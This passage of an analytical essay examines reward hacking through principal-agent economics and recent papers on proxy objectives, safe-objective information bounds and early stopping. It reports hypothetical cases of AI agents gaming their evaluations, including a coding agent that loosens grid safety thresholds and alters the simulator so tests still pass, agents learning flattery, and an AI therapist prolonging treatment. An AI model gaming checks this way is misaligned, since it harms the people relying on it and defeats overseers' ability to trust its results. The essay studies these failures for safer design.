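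The result is much worse when the measure rewards something harmful. Suppose the third activity is riding on the pavement. Each unit of it adds as much to the delivery count as a unit of honest work but does 2 units of harm, so v = (1, 1, −2) and p = (1, 1, 1). Then v·p is zero, so the best strength is also zero. If the company paid a rate of 1, the courier would put one unit of effort into each activity. The benefits and harm would cancel out, leaving a surplus of −1.5 after the cost of effort. If riding on the pavement did only 1 unit of harm, the best strength would be one third and the surplus one sixth.

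The half-weight on safety recovers most of the loss because each task gets steadily harder as the courier puts more effort into it, which keeps the courier from doing only what pays best. The delivery agent in the earlier example had no such limit, so it cut safety to the minimum even when the proxy gave safety almost full weight. A roughly correct measure is therefore much safer with a worker whose tasks get harder with effort than with an agent that takes any available gain.

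### A guarantee when some actions are unknown

So far the principal has known everything the agent can do. The designers of the boat-racing agent did not know about the lagoon, and designers of more capable agents will miss more. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, studies a principal who knows only some of the agent's possible actions and cannot assign probabilities to the others. This principal judges each contract by its guarantee, which is the worst expected result it could produce. Pay depends on output and cannot be negative. Carroll proves that no contract has a better guarantee than the best linear one, which pays the agent a fixed share of output.

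Suppose the principal knows one action that yields output worth 100 and costs the agent 25. If the agent receives half the output, this action pays it 50 and leaves it 25 after costs. The agent may know of other actions, but it will choose one of them only if that leaves it at least 25. Because costs cannot be negative, its expected pay must also be at least 25. The principal keeps the other half of the output, so its expected share is also at least 25, whichever action the agent chooses.

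For any share α, and a known action with expected output y and cost c, the guarantee is

((1 − α) ÷ α) × (αy − c).

The principal's guaranteed payoff is highest when α = √(c ÷ y), which is one half in this example. That share guarantees 25, while a share of 0.4 guarantees 22.5 and a share of 0.6 guarantees 23.3. With a share of one half, the principal would receive 50 if the agent took the known action. But if a costless action that yielded slightly more than 50 were available, the agent would prefer it, and the principal would receive slightly more than 25.

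Other pay rules make it easier for the agent to earn as much while producing less. Suppose the principal pays 50 whenever output reaches 60, and nothing otherwise. If the known action reliably yields 100, it still leaves the agent with 25 after costs. But the agent might find a costless trick that yields exactly 60 a little over half the time and zero otherwise. On average, output would be about 30, the agent would earn slightly more than 25, and the principal would keep only about 5. Carroll explains that the principal knows very little about what the agent will do, except that the agent will do at least as well for itself as it could with the known actions. Under a fixed share, this is enough to set a lower limit on the principal's own payoff.

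The argument holds only if output includes everything the principal cares about. Suppose the agent finds a costless action that yields measured output of 60 but causes 200 in damage that the contract does not measure. The agent takes the action because it earns 30 instead of 25. The principal keeps 30 but loses 200 to the damage, ending with −170.

Measuring the damage would not fully solve the problem with a human contractor, because his pay cannot fall below zero. Consider a contractor who receives half of any positive output and pays nothing towards losses. A costless gamble that yields 100 half the time and −1,000 the other half earns him 25 on average, while the principal loses 475 on average. An AI designer has more freedom, since a reward can be as negative as the designer likes. The designer can therefore subtract all measured harm from the agent's reward, but the guarantee still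 does not cover unmeasured harm.

Carroll warns that the model does not suit situations where the agent could gain a great deal privately from undesirable actions, such as stealing all the output. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) research agenda, lists a closely related gap as an open problem. Carroll's result assumes that the agent has no actions, such as corporate sabotage, that could severely harm the principal, and AISI does not want to assume this of AI agents. It asks what the best mechanism would be if such actions were possible, given that lowering the probability of harm may also make the system less useful.

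### An evaluation that covers part of the work

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, published in March 2026, Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang apply the multitask model directly to AI agents. They start from five axioms:

- The quality of the agent's work has N dimensions, where N is at least two.
- The evaluation covers only K of these dimensions, where K is less than N.
- The agent's behavior responds to the evaluation.
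- The agent has a limited amount of effort to divide among the dimensions.
- Each tool the agent can use adds at least one dimension of quality, and a fixed fraction of the pairs of tools add another, because the agent can use each tool correctly and still combine them badly.

More effort on a dimension improves its quality, with diminishing returns. The principal gives each dimension i a true weight wᵢ, and the evaluation gives each dimension it covers a reward weight rᵢ. Wang and Huang assume that the agent acts as if it weighted a covered dimension by λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ and an uncovered one by (1 − λ)wᵢ. The number λ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than the principal's own values, drives the agent's behavior.

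By Proposition 1, the agent puts no more effort into the uncovered dimensions than the principal would want, and usually less, and the total value of the work is lower than it could be. The proof uses the ratio of the agent's weight to the true weight on each dimension, which is 1 − λ for every uncovered dimension and higher for every covered one. Because its effort is limited, the agent moves effort away from the uncovered dimensions, where the ratio is lowest.

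For example, suppose the delivery company's true weights for speed, reliability and safety are all 1, but the reward weights in its evaluation are 2, 1 and 0. Let λ be 0.5, and let the quality of each dimension be the square root of the effort spent on it. An agent maximizing a weighted sum of square roots divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights.

| | Speed | Reliability | Safety |
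|---|---|---|---|
| True weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward weight | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight the agent acts on | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share of the agent's effort | 64% | 29% | 7% |
| Share the company would want | 33% | 33% | 33% |

With one unit of effort in total, the best possible value is √3, or about 1.73. The agent achieves 3 ÷ √3.5, or about 1.60, so the company loses 7.4 percent of the possible value. Safety falls by more than half, but faster deliveries make up for part of this loss.

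Wang and Huang define a *distortion index* for each dimension as the agent's weight divided by the true weight. In the example, it is 1.5 for speed, 1 for reliability and 0.5 for safety. They argue that a designer can calculate it before deployment. The designer can find the reward weights by differentiating the reward model (the program that scores the agent's outputs) or by making small changes to outputs and watching the score. Experts or users can supply the true weights, and the designer can estimate λ by comparing the agent's behavior with and without evaluation. In their illustration, human raters struggle to tell correct but unwelcome answers from wrong but pleasing ones, so a reward model trained on the ratings gives user satisfaction too much weight and the agent learns to flatter.

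The index is useful for finding the dimensions most at risk, but the designer should compare the indices with one another rather than with 1. One of the paper's corollaries states that if all dimensions respond to effort in the same way, the agent over-invests in any covered dimension with an index above 1. This is wrong because effort is limited, so such a dimension can receive too little if another has an even higher index. If the reward weights in the example were 10, 1.2 and 0, reliability would have an index of 1.1 but would receive only 4 percent of the effort, far below the ideal third. The designer also has to list the dimensions first, and so cannot use the index to find an attribute that nobody thought of.

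### More tools and more gaps

Wang and Huang also argue that reward hacking gets worse as agents gain tools. If every pair of tools interacts, an agent with 10 tools has at least 10 + 45 = 55 dimensions of quality, and an agent with 100 tools has at least 5,050. A company that can run only three checks per tool covers at most 55 percent of the dimensions for the first agent and 6 percent for the second. The covered share approaches zero unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools, which they consider unsustainable in practice. They conclude in the abstract that the severity of hacking "increases structurally and without bound".

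The fall in coverage follows from their assumptions, but the conclusion that distortion grows as coverage shrinks needs a further step. Their proof cites Proposition 1 for this, but that proposition shows only that some distortion exists whenever coverage is incomplete. In the same model, distortion can shrink as more of the work goes unevaluated.

Suppose every dimension has a true weight of 1, the evaluation covers just one of them with a reward weight of 2, and λ is again 0.5. The company loses 10.6 percent of the possible value with two dimensions in total, the same 10.6 percent with ten, and less than 2 percent with a hundred. The loss is small with a hundred because the agent gives all the uncovered dimensions the same reduced weight, so it still divides its effort sensibly among them, and little effort shifts from those ninety-nine to the covered one.

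The damage from extra tools depends on how much of the principal's values the agent has absorbed. If λ is 0.99, the loss grows from 29 percent with two dimensions to 85 percent with a hundred. The danger is therefore real for an agent that puts little weight on anything except its evaluation, but the number of gaps alone does not determine the damage. Wang and Huang reasonably propose giving the same model more and more tools and measuring how well it does on qualities that the evaluation ignores, which would be more informative than the proof.

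Wang and Huang also give a weak answer to the objection that a company might use one overall judgment of everything the agent did, which would cover all the interactions between tools without listing them. They reply that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, so K is 1 however sophisticated the evaluator is. But if that score happened to equal true utility, an agent that maximized it would do exactly what the company wanted. In the courier model, v and p would point in the same direction and the company would lose nothing. The loss depends on which qualities raise or lower the score, and at what rates, not on how many numbers the evaluator reports. A real evaluator will miss some qualities and misjudge others, so an overall score may still be badly distorted, and the designer has to check the evaluator's judgments to find out.

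### Neglect and destruction

The losses in Wang and Huang's model are limited because quality on a dimension cannot fall below zero, its level when the agent spends no effort there. Even if λ were 1 and the delivery agent ignored safety altogether, the company in the example would lose only 22.5 percent of the possible value. Reward hacking wastes value in this model, but no choice of reward weights can bring the total below zero, which is what the company would have without an agent.

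This is because nothing exists before the agent starts work, so it can neglect what the evaluation leaves out but cannot destroy it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the agent can do more harm because it can use up things the principal already has. In the earlier delivery example, the company began with plenty of safety, and an agent that used it all up left the company worse off than at the start, even if safety never fell below zero.

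If an assistant that drafts reports neglects accuracy, the user may get a poor report. If it can also overwrite the company's records, it can destroy accurate information that took years to collect. A designer should therefore ask whether the agent can destroy an attribute that the objective omits or can only fail to provide it. An approximate measure may be good enough when the agent can only fail to provide the attribute, and the multitask models then give a fair estimate of the loss. Those models understate the risk when the agent can also destroy what already exists.

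Adding a tool that lets an agent delete files, move money or control machinery may also lead it to destroy things it previously only neglected. This can happen with the first such tool, long before the number of tool combinations becomes large. Wang and Huang separately conjecture that sufficiently capable agents would begin to degrade the evaluation itself.

### Why a smaller reward does not restrain an optimizer

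An employer who distrusts a measure can pay less for it. In the courier model, cutting the pay rate from 1 to 0.1 also cuts the effort on speed and reliability from 1 to 0.1, because the courier weighs the pay against the effort.

A pure optimizer has nothing to weigh its reward against, so multiplying the reward by any positive number does not change which behavior scores best. Suppose the company multiplies the delivery agent's reward by 0.1. The state (6, 6, −6) now scores 1.2 instead of 12, and the best feasible state for the company, (2, 2, 2), scores 0.4 instead of 4. The agent still prefers the disastrous state. Rescaling can, however, affect how quickly or stably some training methods learn. The agent also uses electricity and computing time, but it has no reason to save them unless its objective penalizes their use.

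Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor does not care how she divides her eight hours, so a one-cent bonus redirects all of them, just as a $50 bonus would. Her employer can avoid this by paying a fixed wage and telling her what to do. The equivalent for an AI agent is a constant reward, but an agent can't learn a task from it because it doesn't favor any behavior over another. A constant reward can therefore work only if earlier training has already produced a system that follows instructions well.

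Changing the strength of a reward has no important effect unless the objective also contains a term that competes with it, such as a penalty for departing from a base policy (reference behavior that the designer considers acceptably safe). In Wang and Huang's model, the principal's values serve as the competing term to the extent that the agent has absorbed them.

Some research on contracts for AI still assumes that effort is costly to the agent. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch*, Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026) present contract design as increasingly relevant to delegating tasks to AI systems. They study an agent with mistaken beliefs about how its actions affect the world. The agent receives payments, bears a cost for each action and can turn down a contract, and the principal looks for the lowest payment that makes a given action worthwhile for the agent. A designer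 can use such results only if the AI system has costs that a payment must cover.

Other advice from economics does not depend on how burdensome effort is. Employers can restrict what workers do as well as reward it, and Holmstrom and Milgrom find that restrictions on outside activities should be tightest when performance in the main job is hard to measure. By the same reasoning, an agent whose work is hard to evaluate should have fewer tools and permissions than one whose work is easy to check.

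Employers can also divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis favors giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, with stronger incentives for the first. The delivery company could reward one agent for planning fast routes and have a separate team maintain the brakes, with its own budget that the agent cannot touch. This does not help with speed and pedestrian safety, because whatever steers the vehicle decides about both at the same moment, so the tasks cannot be separated.

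Finally, an employer can choose whom to hire. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) considers companies that pursue both profit and social impact, where profit is easier to measure. It shows that the best manager may be biased towards impact, because the company can then reward profit strongly without distorting the manager's decisions.

As a rough illustration, suppose the courier in the model cares enough about safety to put one unit of effort into it without being paid. The company can then pay the full rate for speed and reliability, and the courier chooses (1, 1, 1), which is exactly what the company wants, even though the company still doesn't measure safety. The AI equivalent would be to train an agent to be cautious first and then reward it for speed. The designer would have to instill a concern for something that is hard to measure and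 make sure the later reward doesn't train that concern away. An employer can at least look for someone who already has it.

### The dispute over principal-agent models

Researchers disagree about how well the economics of principals and agents applies to AI risk. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a scenario in which society relies increasingly on AI systems that pursue proxies, and systems that seek influence gain ground. The economist Robin Hanson read it as a claim that AI agents would exploit their principals far more than human agents do. Economists call the extra benefit an agent gains from imperfect supervision an *agency rent*. Hanson argued that anyone who expects AI to differ radically from the cases in the large literature on agency must show why.

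In Christiano's scenario, AI systems need only extract ordinary rents from imperfect supervision. The main loss comes later, when they use those rents to acquire lasting influence. Principal-agent models cover how much an agent can extract but not what it does afterwards, so small rents in those models are not evidence for or against his scenario.

The models are also weak evidence about accidents, where an agent does something catastrophic that its principal never considered. Most of them assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent, which rules out such accidents from the start. They seldom describe an agent that is more capable than its principal, and their results often change when a detail of the task changes. Some economists doubt that adding unforeseen actions would teach us much, because the conclusion would follow almost directly from the actions the modeler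 chose to add.

Hanson answers that every theory makes partly false assumptions, so pointing them out is not enough. Workers have always been able to do things their employers had not thought of. If models that leave out such surprises failed to explain a large share of real agency problems, economists would have had good reason to build better ones. He also thinks a model can be useful when its conclusions follow quickly from its assumptions, as those of supply and demand do.

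Hanson is right that simple models can be useful, and some of them do cover unknown actions. In Carroll's model, the principal gets a guarantee without knowing what else the agent might do. But the guarantee depends on excluding severe unmeasured harm, which is the possibility that worries people about AI. The courier model can include a harmful action, and its recommendation is correct once the designer enters −2 for riding on the pavement. But it cannot predict that the agent will discover the pavement, or be used to establish that the harm is 2 rather than 2,000. To work those out, the designer needs to know what the agent can reach and what it could damage there.

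## Estimating how much information a safe objective needs

The agents in the earlier examples drove some attributes to their lowest possible values because whoever listed the attributes had missed them. Instead of listing attributes, a designer could have reviewers compare pairs of whole outcomes, train a program to predict which outcome they prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. In principle this omits nothing, because reviewers can object to anything they see. But the learned reward will contain errors, so the designer needs to know how accurate it must be before letting a capable agent optimize it.

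*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy, estimates in bits how much information a safe objective needs. The paper calls an objective *consequentialist* if it depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent achieved it. A *deontological* objective judges the actions themselves, as when a system learns to imitate people. With a consequentialist objective, a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but the agent may use methods that nobody considered.

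In the paper's example, a utility company uses a coding agent to maintain the software for an energy grid. The company rewards the agent for keeping outages low and for passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. The company could rule out both tricks once it knew about them, but the paper argues there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance.

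### What counts as a catastrophe

The paper defines catastrophe using the idea of an *uninformed policy*, a way of behaving chosen without any information about the world or about what the designer wants. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and stay there. The best expected true reward from such a policy is the *contemporary value*, V₀, which the paper treats as the value of the designer's position before any AI is at work.

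An *uninformed reward function* also contains no information about the world or the designer's wishes, but the agent maximizing it knows the world very well. If an untrained network scored a superintelligent robot's camera images, the robot would rearrange the world to produce whatever images happened to score highest. The best expected true reward from such a function is the *primordial value*, which is probably far below V₀, according to the paper. On this account, a robot lying on the floor can't do much harm because causing a disaster takes competence.

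Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold T, which the designer can set anywhere between V₀ and a baseline term b. This baseline is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward under that best uninformed function. True reward lies between −1 and 1, and according to the paper, b should be close to zero because the vast majority of outcomes are worth almost nothing to people.

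This definition allows T to be just below V₀, so a small loss could count as a catastrophe. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) address this by measuring how large the loss is relative to the difference between two values. The *baseline value* is what the designer gets if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* is the value of a very simple sequence of states that has nothing to do with human preferences. Performance is η-catastrophic if it loses at least a fraction η of the difference between the two. In their small grid example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has undone half of what people had or could expect. A robot that breaks a vase also leaves its owner below the baseline, but only by a tiny fraction of that difference.

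They illustrate the orthogonal value with Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. If a player has spent a long time building a city, replacing every block with a random one or with air would be a catastrophe. It would still be much better than what a malicious agent could do, such as giving a designer who is afraid of spiders a city of giant spiders. The random or empty city is closer to the usual worry about misaligned AI, where the agent is indifferent to what people want rather than hostile to it.

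### The lower bound

The proxy can be safe only if it contains enough information about the true reward. The paper measures this with *mutual information*, the number of bits learned about one quantity by observing another. If the designer conveys preferences in a message of fixed length, the message needs at least as many bits as the mutual information between the proxy and the true reward.

Theorem 1 applies to an agent that knows its environment and finds the best policy for its proxy. If the agent's expected true reward is at least T, the proxy must contain at least this many bits:

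(1 ÷ p) × [T log₂(T ÷ b) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T) ÷ (1 − b))].

Here p is the *attainability* of the most attainable outcome, meaning the probability that a capable agent trying to bring it about would succeed, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The theorem makes two strong assumptions. The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and they are also independent of what the agent can bring about.

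The paper proves a simple special case that shows where the formula comes from. Suppose each outcome is either safe (reward 1) or unsafe (reward 0). One outcome in a hundred is safe and one in a million is attainable. The agent can choose any attainable outcome, and the designer wants it to choose a safe one at least half the time.

1. Divide the outcomes at random into a million groups. Then draw one group at random and make only its outcomes attainable.
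2. The designer has to fix the proxy before the draw. Whichever group comes up, the agent chooses the outcome in it that the proxy ranks highest.
3. The top-ranked outcome must therefore be safe in about half of the groups. If the proxy contained no information, it would be safe in only one group in a hundred.
4. Raising the success rate from 0.01 to 0.5 requires an average of at least 2.33 bits per group.
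5. Rewards in different groups are independent, so information about one group does not help with another. The total is at least 2.33 million bits.

The paper describes this as a contingency plan. The designer does not know which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy has to cover the alternatives as well as one safe outcome.

But 2.33 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, or roughly 50,000 words of plain text. If the information came from people choosing between two outcomes, each answer would provide at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.33 million answers. At a minute each, that would take about 39,000 hours, or around twenty years of full-time work for one person. A large company could afford this. The bound is a minimum, though, and a safe proxy might need much more information.

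### How the requirement becomes prohibitive

The bound is sensitive to attainability but much less so to b, which enters through a logarithm. The table keeps T at 0.5.

| Baseline term b | Attainability p | Minimum information | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | One in a million | 2.3 million bits | 290 kilobytes |
| 0.000001 | One in a million | 9.0 million bits | 1.1 megabytes |
| 0.01 | One in a billion | 2.3 billion bits | 290 megabytes |
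| 2^(−16 trillion) | One in a million | 8 × 10¹⁸ bits | A million terabytes |

The figures in the last row are similar to those in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. An outcome for the coding agent is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. The paper suggests that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the contingency plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes.

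This estimate uses the number of bits needed to describe an outcome in full, while the theorem counts only the bits needed to identify some safe outcome. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, about seven bits are enough to pick out a safe one, however long its full description is. Each outcome would need a terabyte only if b were about 2^(−16 trillion), which is 1 divided by a number with nearly five trillion digits.

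Safe outcomes could be that rare if every possible arrangement of data counts as an outcome. Specifying one state of a Minecraft world with a billion blocks and 440 types of block takes 8.8 billion bits. Almost all of these states are random jumbles. If the designer cares only about the million blocks where the city stands, 8.8 million bits are enough to specify the city exactly, and the other blocks can be anything. A designer who would accept any of many cities needs even fewer bits.

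A short instruction such as "not a random jumble" would also exclude almost all the bad states at once. The theorem does not account for such instructions, because it assumes that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of any other.

### Outcomes that resemble each other

If rewards were independent across outcomes, an agent that learned one blackout is bad could infer nothing about a blackout a minute later. The paper acknowledges this limitation and addresses it in Theorem 2, which sorts outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, and different cells have independent rewards, so the agent can generalize perfectly within a cell but not at all between cells. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the probability that the agent can bring about some outcome in the most attainable cell.

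The paper argues that this hardly helps. Suppose each policy leads to one definite outcome, and the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. A cell is then no more attainable than a single outcome, and the bound still has a factor of millions or billions.

That conclusion depends almost entirely on the outcomes in a cell being attainable together. Suppose instead that each cell contains a million outcomes, each attainable with a probability of one in a million, independently of the others. The probability p that at least one is attainable is then 0.63, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to less than four.

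In the energy grid, attainability probably depends both on details that differ between the outcomes in a cell and on factors they share. Two records of next year that differ only in the millisecond at which a sensor reported are equally good, so they belong in the same cell, but an agent that can bring about one often can't bring about the other. Such details make each record enormous and hard to attain exactly, and they are what distinguishes the outcomes within a cell. But whether the grid can get through a heat wave affects every outcome in the cell together. The attainability of a broad cell such as "no blackout next year" is surely much higher than one in a million.

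The cell where the agent does nothing and people run the grid as before may be attainable almost everywhere. A reward for doing nothing takes very few bits to specify. It would usually be safe but useless, though a very capable agent might still interfere with anyone who could put it back to work. The large information requirement therefore applies to objectives that are both safe and useful.

The theorem also assumes that what people value is independent of what the agent can bring about. Marklund and colleagues give reasons to doubt this in their later paper, where they argue that the current state of the world carries information about human preferences. People have changed their surroundings to suit themselves and still do. They also evolved here, which is why they need the oxygen that the air contains. An agent could learn a good deal about what people want by looking at what they have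 built and maintained.

The agent in Theorem 1 can't use this information, because its proxy is fixed before it learns about the environment. In the special case, ordinary behavior leads to safe outcomes more often than chance would, but the agent looks only at the proxy scores of the outcomes it can reach. A designer can avoid this limitation by penalizing changes to the present state or by letting the agent keep learning about preferences as it works. The paper recommends continued learning, and also shows that limiting the agent's capabilities can make a poorly informed proxy useful.

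How the theorem applies to current systems is less clear. Developers often train a system by reinforcement learning for a limited time and then deploy it without further training. Such a system doesn't explicitly search for the policy with the highest proxy score, and the paper leaves open when it would act as if it did.

### What a pretrained model already knows

Developers build most current agents on language models pretrained on large amounts of human text that includes long discussions of blackouts, broken vases and injured pedestrians. They can then rely on what the model has learned instead of teaching it each preference separately.

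This does not contradict the theorem, because the text is a message from people about what they value. Its bits count towards the total, but the designer doesn't have to supply them. A terabyte of text takes up 8 trillion bits of storage, over three million times the 2.33 million in the example. Only a small share of those bits concerns human values, and much of the text is repetitive, but the example's requirement still looks small by comparison.

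Pretraining also weakens the assumption of independent rewards. Suppose the true reward depended on a hundred features that the model already recognized, each either good or bad and all equally important. The designer could specify the reward with a hundred bits, one for each feature, which would determine the value of all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Real preferences are more complicated, and a feature missing from the hundred would still be an omitted attribute. But a designer who can use concepts the model has learned may need far fewer bits than one who must rate each outcome.

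Relying too much on a model's knowledge of human values is risky. The model can answer questions about those values correctly while the agent built on it pursues something else, so the knowledge has to enter the reward or otherwise govern the agent's behavior. Human text is also mostly about situations that people have experienced or imagined, so a reward model built on it may badly misjudge the unusual outcomes that a strong optimizer finds. Developers can test for this by letting an agent optimize against the reward model and having people examine the highest-scoring results. A score on a test of moral knowledge is weaker evidence, because the test's questions weren't chosen to expose the model's errors.

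### Learning the wrong thing from correct answers

A proxy can contain all the information about the true reward and still be unsafe. If a designer reversed the sign of every true reward, no information would be lost, but maximizing the proxy would minimize the true reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes a more realistic way for a learning system to misinterpret good information.

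Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that assumes she likes the taste will cook more vegetables, when she would rather have a healthier ice cream. Health is then a *terminal goal*, something she wants for its own sake, and eating vegetables is an *instrumental goal*, a means to it. Common methods of learning rewards from people's choices do not distinguish between these two kinds of goal.

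The paper's main example is the one described earlier, in which an agent stays at a step towards its goal because the designer rewarded that step by mistake. To see how small the mistake can be, suppose the true reward is 0 in the common state, −1 in the instrumental state and 100 at the goal, the example's three states, and that each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with probability 0.01.

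An agent that always moves on takes about 102 steps to complete the cycle and earns 99, an average of 0.97 per step. If the proxy reward for the instrumental state is above 0.99, the agent stays there instead, and its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible. An error of 2 in the reward for that state is therefore enough to cause the worst outcome, even though the goal is worth 100.

A standard method of reward learning can make a much larger error than this. Suppose people compare single steps from the same state and consider what they expect to happen afterwards, but the learning system assumes they are judging only the immediate reward. The paper proves that, with unlimited data, the system learns the long-run value of each state, up to a constant, instead of its reward.

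| | Common state | Instrumental state | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 100 |
| Learned reward | 0 | 97.1 | 99.0 |

The people in this example are right to value the instrumental state, because it leads to the goal. But the learned reward for that state is almost as high as for the goal, so the agent has no reason to move on. More comparisons of the same kind would not help. The designer needs a learning method that accounts for people's expectations, or questions that separate what people want from what they think will lead to it.

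Something similar happened when researchers trained an agent on the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward. The agent stayed at the top of a ladder that it was supposed to use on the way to a key. The paper also describes a hypothetical AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins with patients resisting a compulsion for about a minute, then for longer. An AI that learned to value these early successes might repeat the short exercises indefinitely, especially because curing the patient would end its opportunities for reward.

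The theorems about severe misalignment cover only the three-state example. According to the paper, the problem probably also arises in other settings where high-reward states are hard to revisit and a low-reward step towards them is easy to repeat. The paper also describes its exact definition of mixing reward with value as probably too strict for real systems. A designer can still check whether the agent could repeat a rewarded step without ever finishing the task.

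### When two rewards never disagree

A designer could ask for a guarantee that improving the proxy never makes the true result worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022; also published as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*) studies when this is possible. It calls two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise. Unhackability is a fairly strict standard, because one such pair rules it out, even if the agent would never switch between those two policies.

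"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the robot may neglect the kitchen, but the proxy never gives a worse set of clean rooms a higher reward than a better one. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it gives a clean attic a higher reward than a clean bedroom and kitchen, so the pair of proxy and true reward is hackable.

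This changes once the robot can choose its actions at random with any probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all such policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy the same way or if one of them is constant. A randomized policy's value is an average, so the agent can adjust the probabilities until even a slight difference between the rewards makes them disagree about which policy is better. Restricting the agent to policies that score well on the proxy does not avoid this problem. With a finite set of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy usually exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a small gap in the proof of this last result and corrected the statement by excluding a special case.

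The delivery example shows how little harm a hackable proxy may do. Suppose the agent can only move along the path (x, x, 6 − 2x) between x = 1 and x = 2, where the proxy and U rise together and so rank all definite states the same way. An even gamble between the two ends has an expected proxy score of 3 and an expected U of −0.58, while a definite state at x = 1.45 has a proxy score of 2.9 and a U of −0.51. The proxy ranks the gamble higher but the company prefers the definite state, so the pair is hackable. Both options are still better than the starting point, where U was −0.754.

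Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative. They suggest that learned rewards may work better as aids to training than as specifications to optimize, and they call for research on proxies that are approximately safe, or safe when optimization is limited.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the result to agents that plan with a model of how the world works. Such an agent can choose the wrong policy even if its reward is exactly right, because the policy that scores higher under its model may score lower in reality. The paper proves that such reversals are unavoidable over a continuous range of policies, unless the model ranks them all correctly or gives them all the same value.

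It also shows how to keep the disagreements small. Let δ be the largest error in the model's predicted probabilities for any action, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. If the agent plans about 10 steps ahead, one policy can't score more than about 100δ better than another under the model and also more than about 100δ worse in reality. At 100 steps, the limit is about 10,000δ. A designer who doubts the agent's model can therefore reduce the risk by having the agent plan over a shorter period.

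A more practical standard compares the agent with existing behavior. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw et al., 2025) defines a proxy as hackable if it is correlated with the true reward under a reference policy, but the policy that maximizes it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy does. Suppose the delivery company's earlier practice is the reference policy and its proxy meets the correlation requirement. The proxy is then hackable if safety can fall to 0, but not if safety has a floor of 1, because the agent then leaves the company better off than before.

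The designer may not know which of many plausible proxies is closest to the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the agent against all proxies that are sufficiently correlated with the true reward. The designer then needs only enough information to rule out the badly wrong proxies, not to identify the right one. But the correlation has to be estimated from observed behavior, and it may not hold for the unfamiliar outcomes that a stronger agent can reach.

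## Limiting how hard the agent optimizes

A designer who cannot write a safe objective can still limit how far the agent pushes the proxy, or how far its behavior departs from what is already known to be acceptable. Scaling down the reward does neither, because a pure optimizer prefers the same behavior at any scale.

In the delivery example, where the company rewards speed and reliability but not safety, true utility peaks at x = 2 and falls below its starting value near x = 2.77. The company can't detect either point from the proxy, so it needs other information to know where to stop.

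Stopping too early loses at most the possible gain of 0.35, whereas stopping too late can lower U by hundreds. If the agent stops at x = 1.5, for example, U is −0.50 and the company still gets about three quarters of that gain.

### Stopping early

The simplest method is to measure true utility at intervals during training and keep the best version of the agent. If the company checks at every half unit of x, it finds values of −0.75, −0.50, −0.41 and −0.53, and goes back to the version at x = 2. This works for measurements the company can make occasionally but not often enough to use as a reward, such as a safety audit that takes experts a week. The checks should take place in a simulation or on a closed track, since stopping the agent later doesn't undo an injury.

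*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that doesn't require measuring the true reward U during training. It describes each policy by its *occupancy measure*, a list of how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of the entries in this list, so the proxy and the true reward each correspond to a fixed direction in the space of such lists. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches the edge of what is possible, and then along the edge. True reward may start to fall when the policy changes direction in this way.

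The rule needs an upper bound θ on the angle between the two rewards. Let φ be the angle between the next training step and the proxy. The angle between that step and the true reward could then be as large as φ + θ, and a step at more than 90 degrees to the true reward lowers it. The proxy's gain per unit of distance is cos φ times its highest possible rate, so the designer should stop when the gain falls below sin θ times that rate. With a bound of 30 degrees, training stops when the next step would gain less than half the maximum. (The inequality in the paper's printed pseudocode runs the wrong way, so engineers should follow its Corollary 1.)

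Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of states. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments, and the rule prevented every fall. But it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The rule stops optimization as soon as reward could fall under any true reward function within the bound, even if the actual one would have kept rising. If the bound is too small, the result can be as bad as unlimited optimization.

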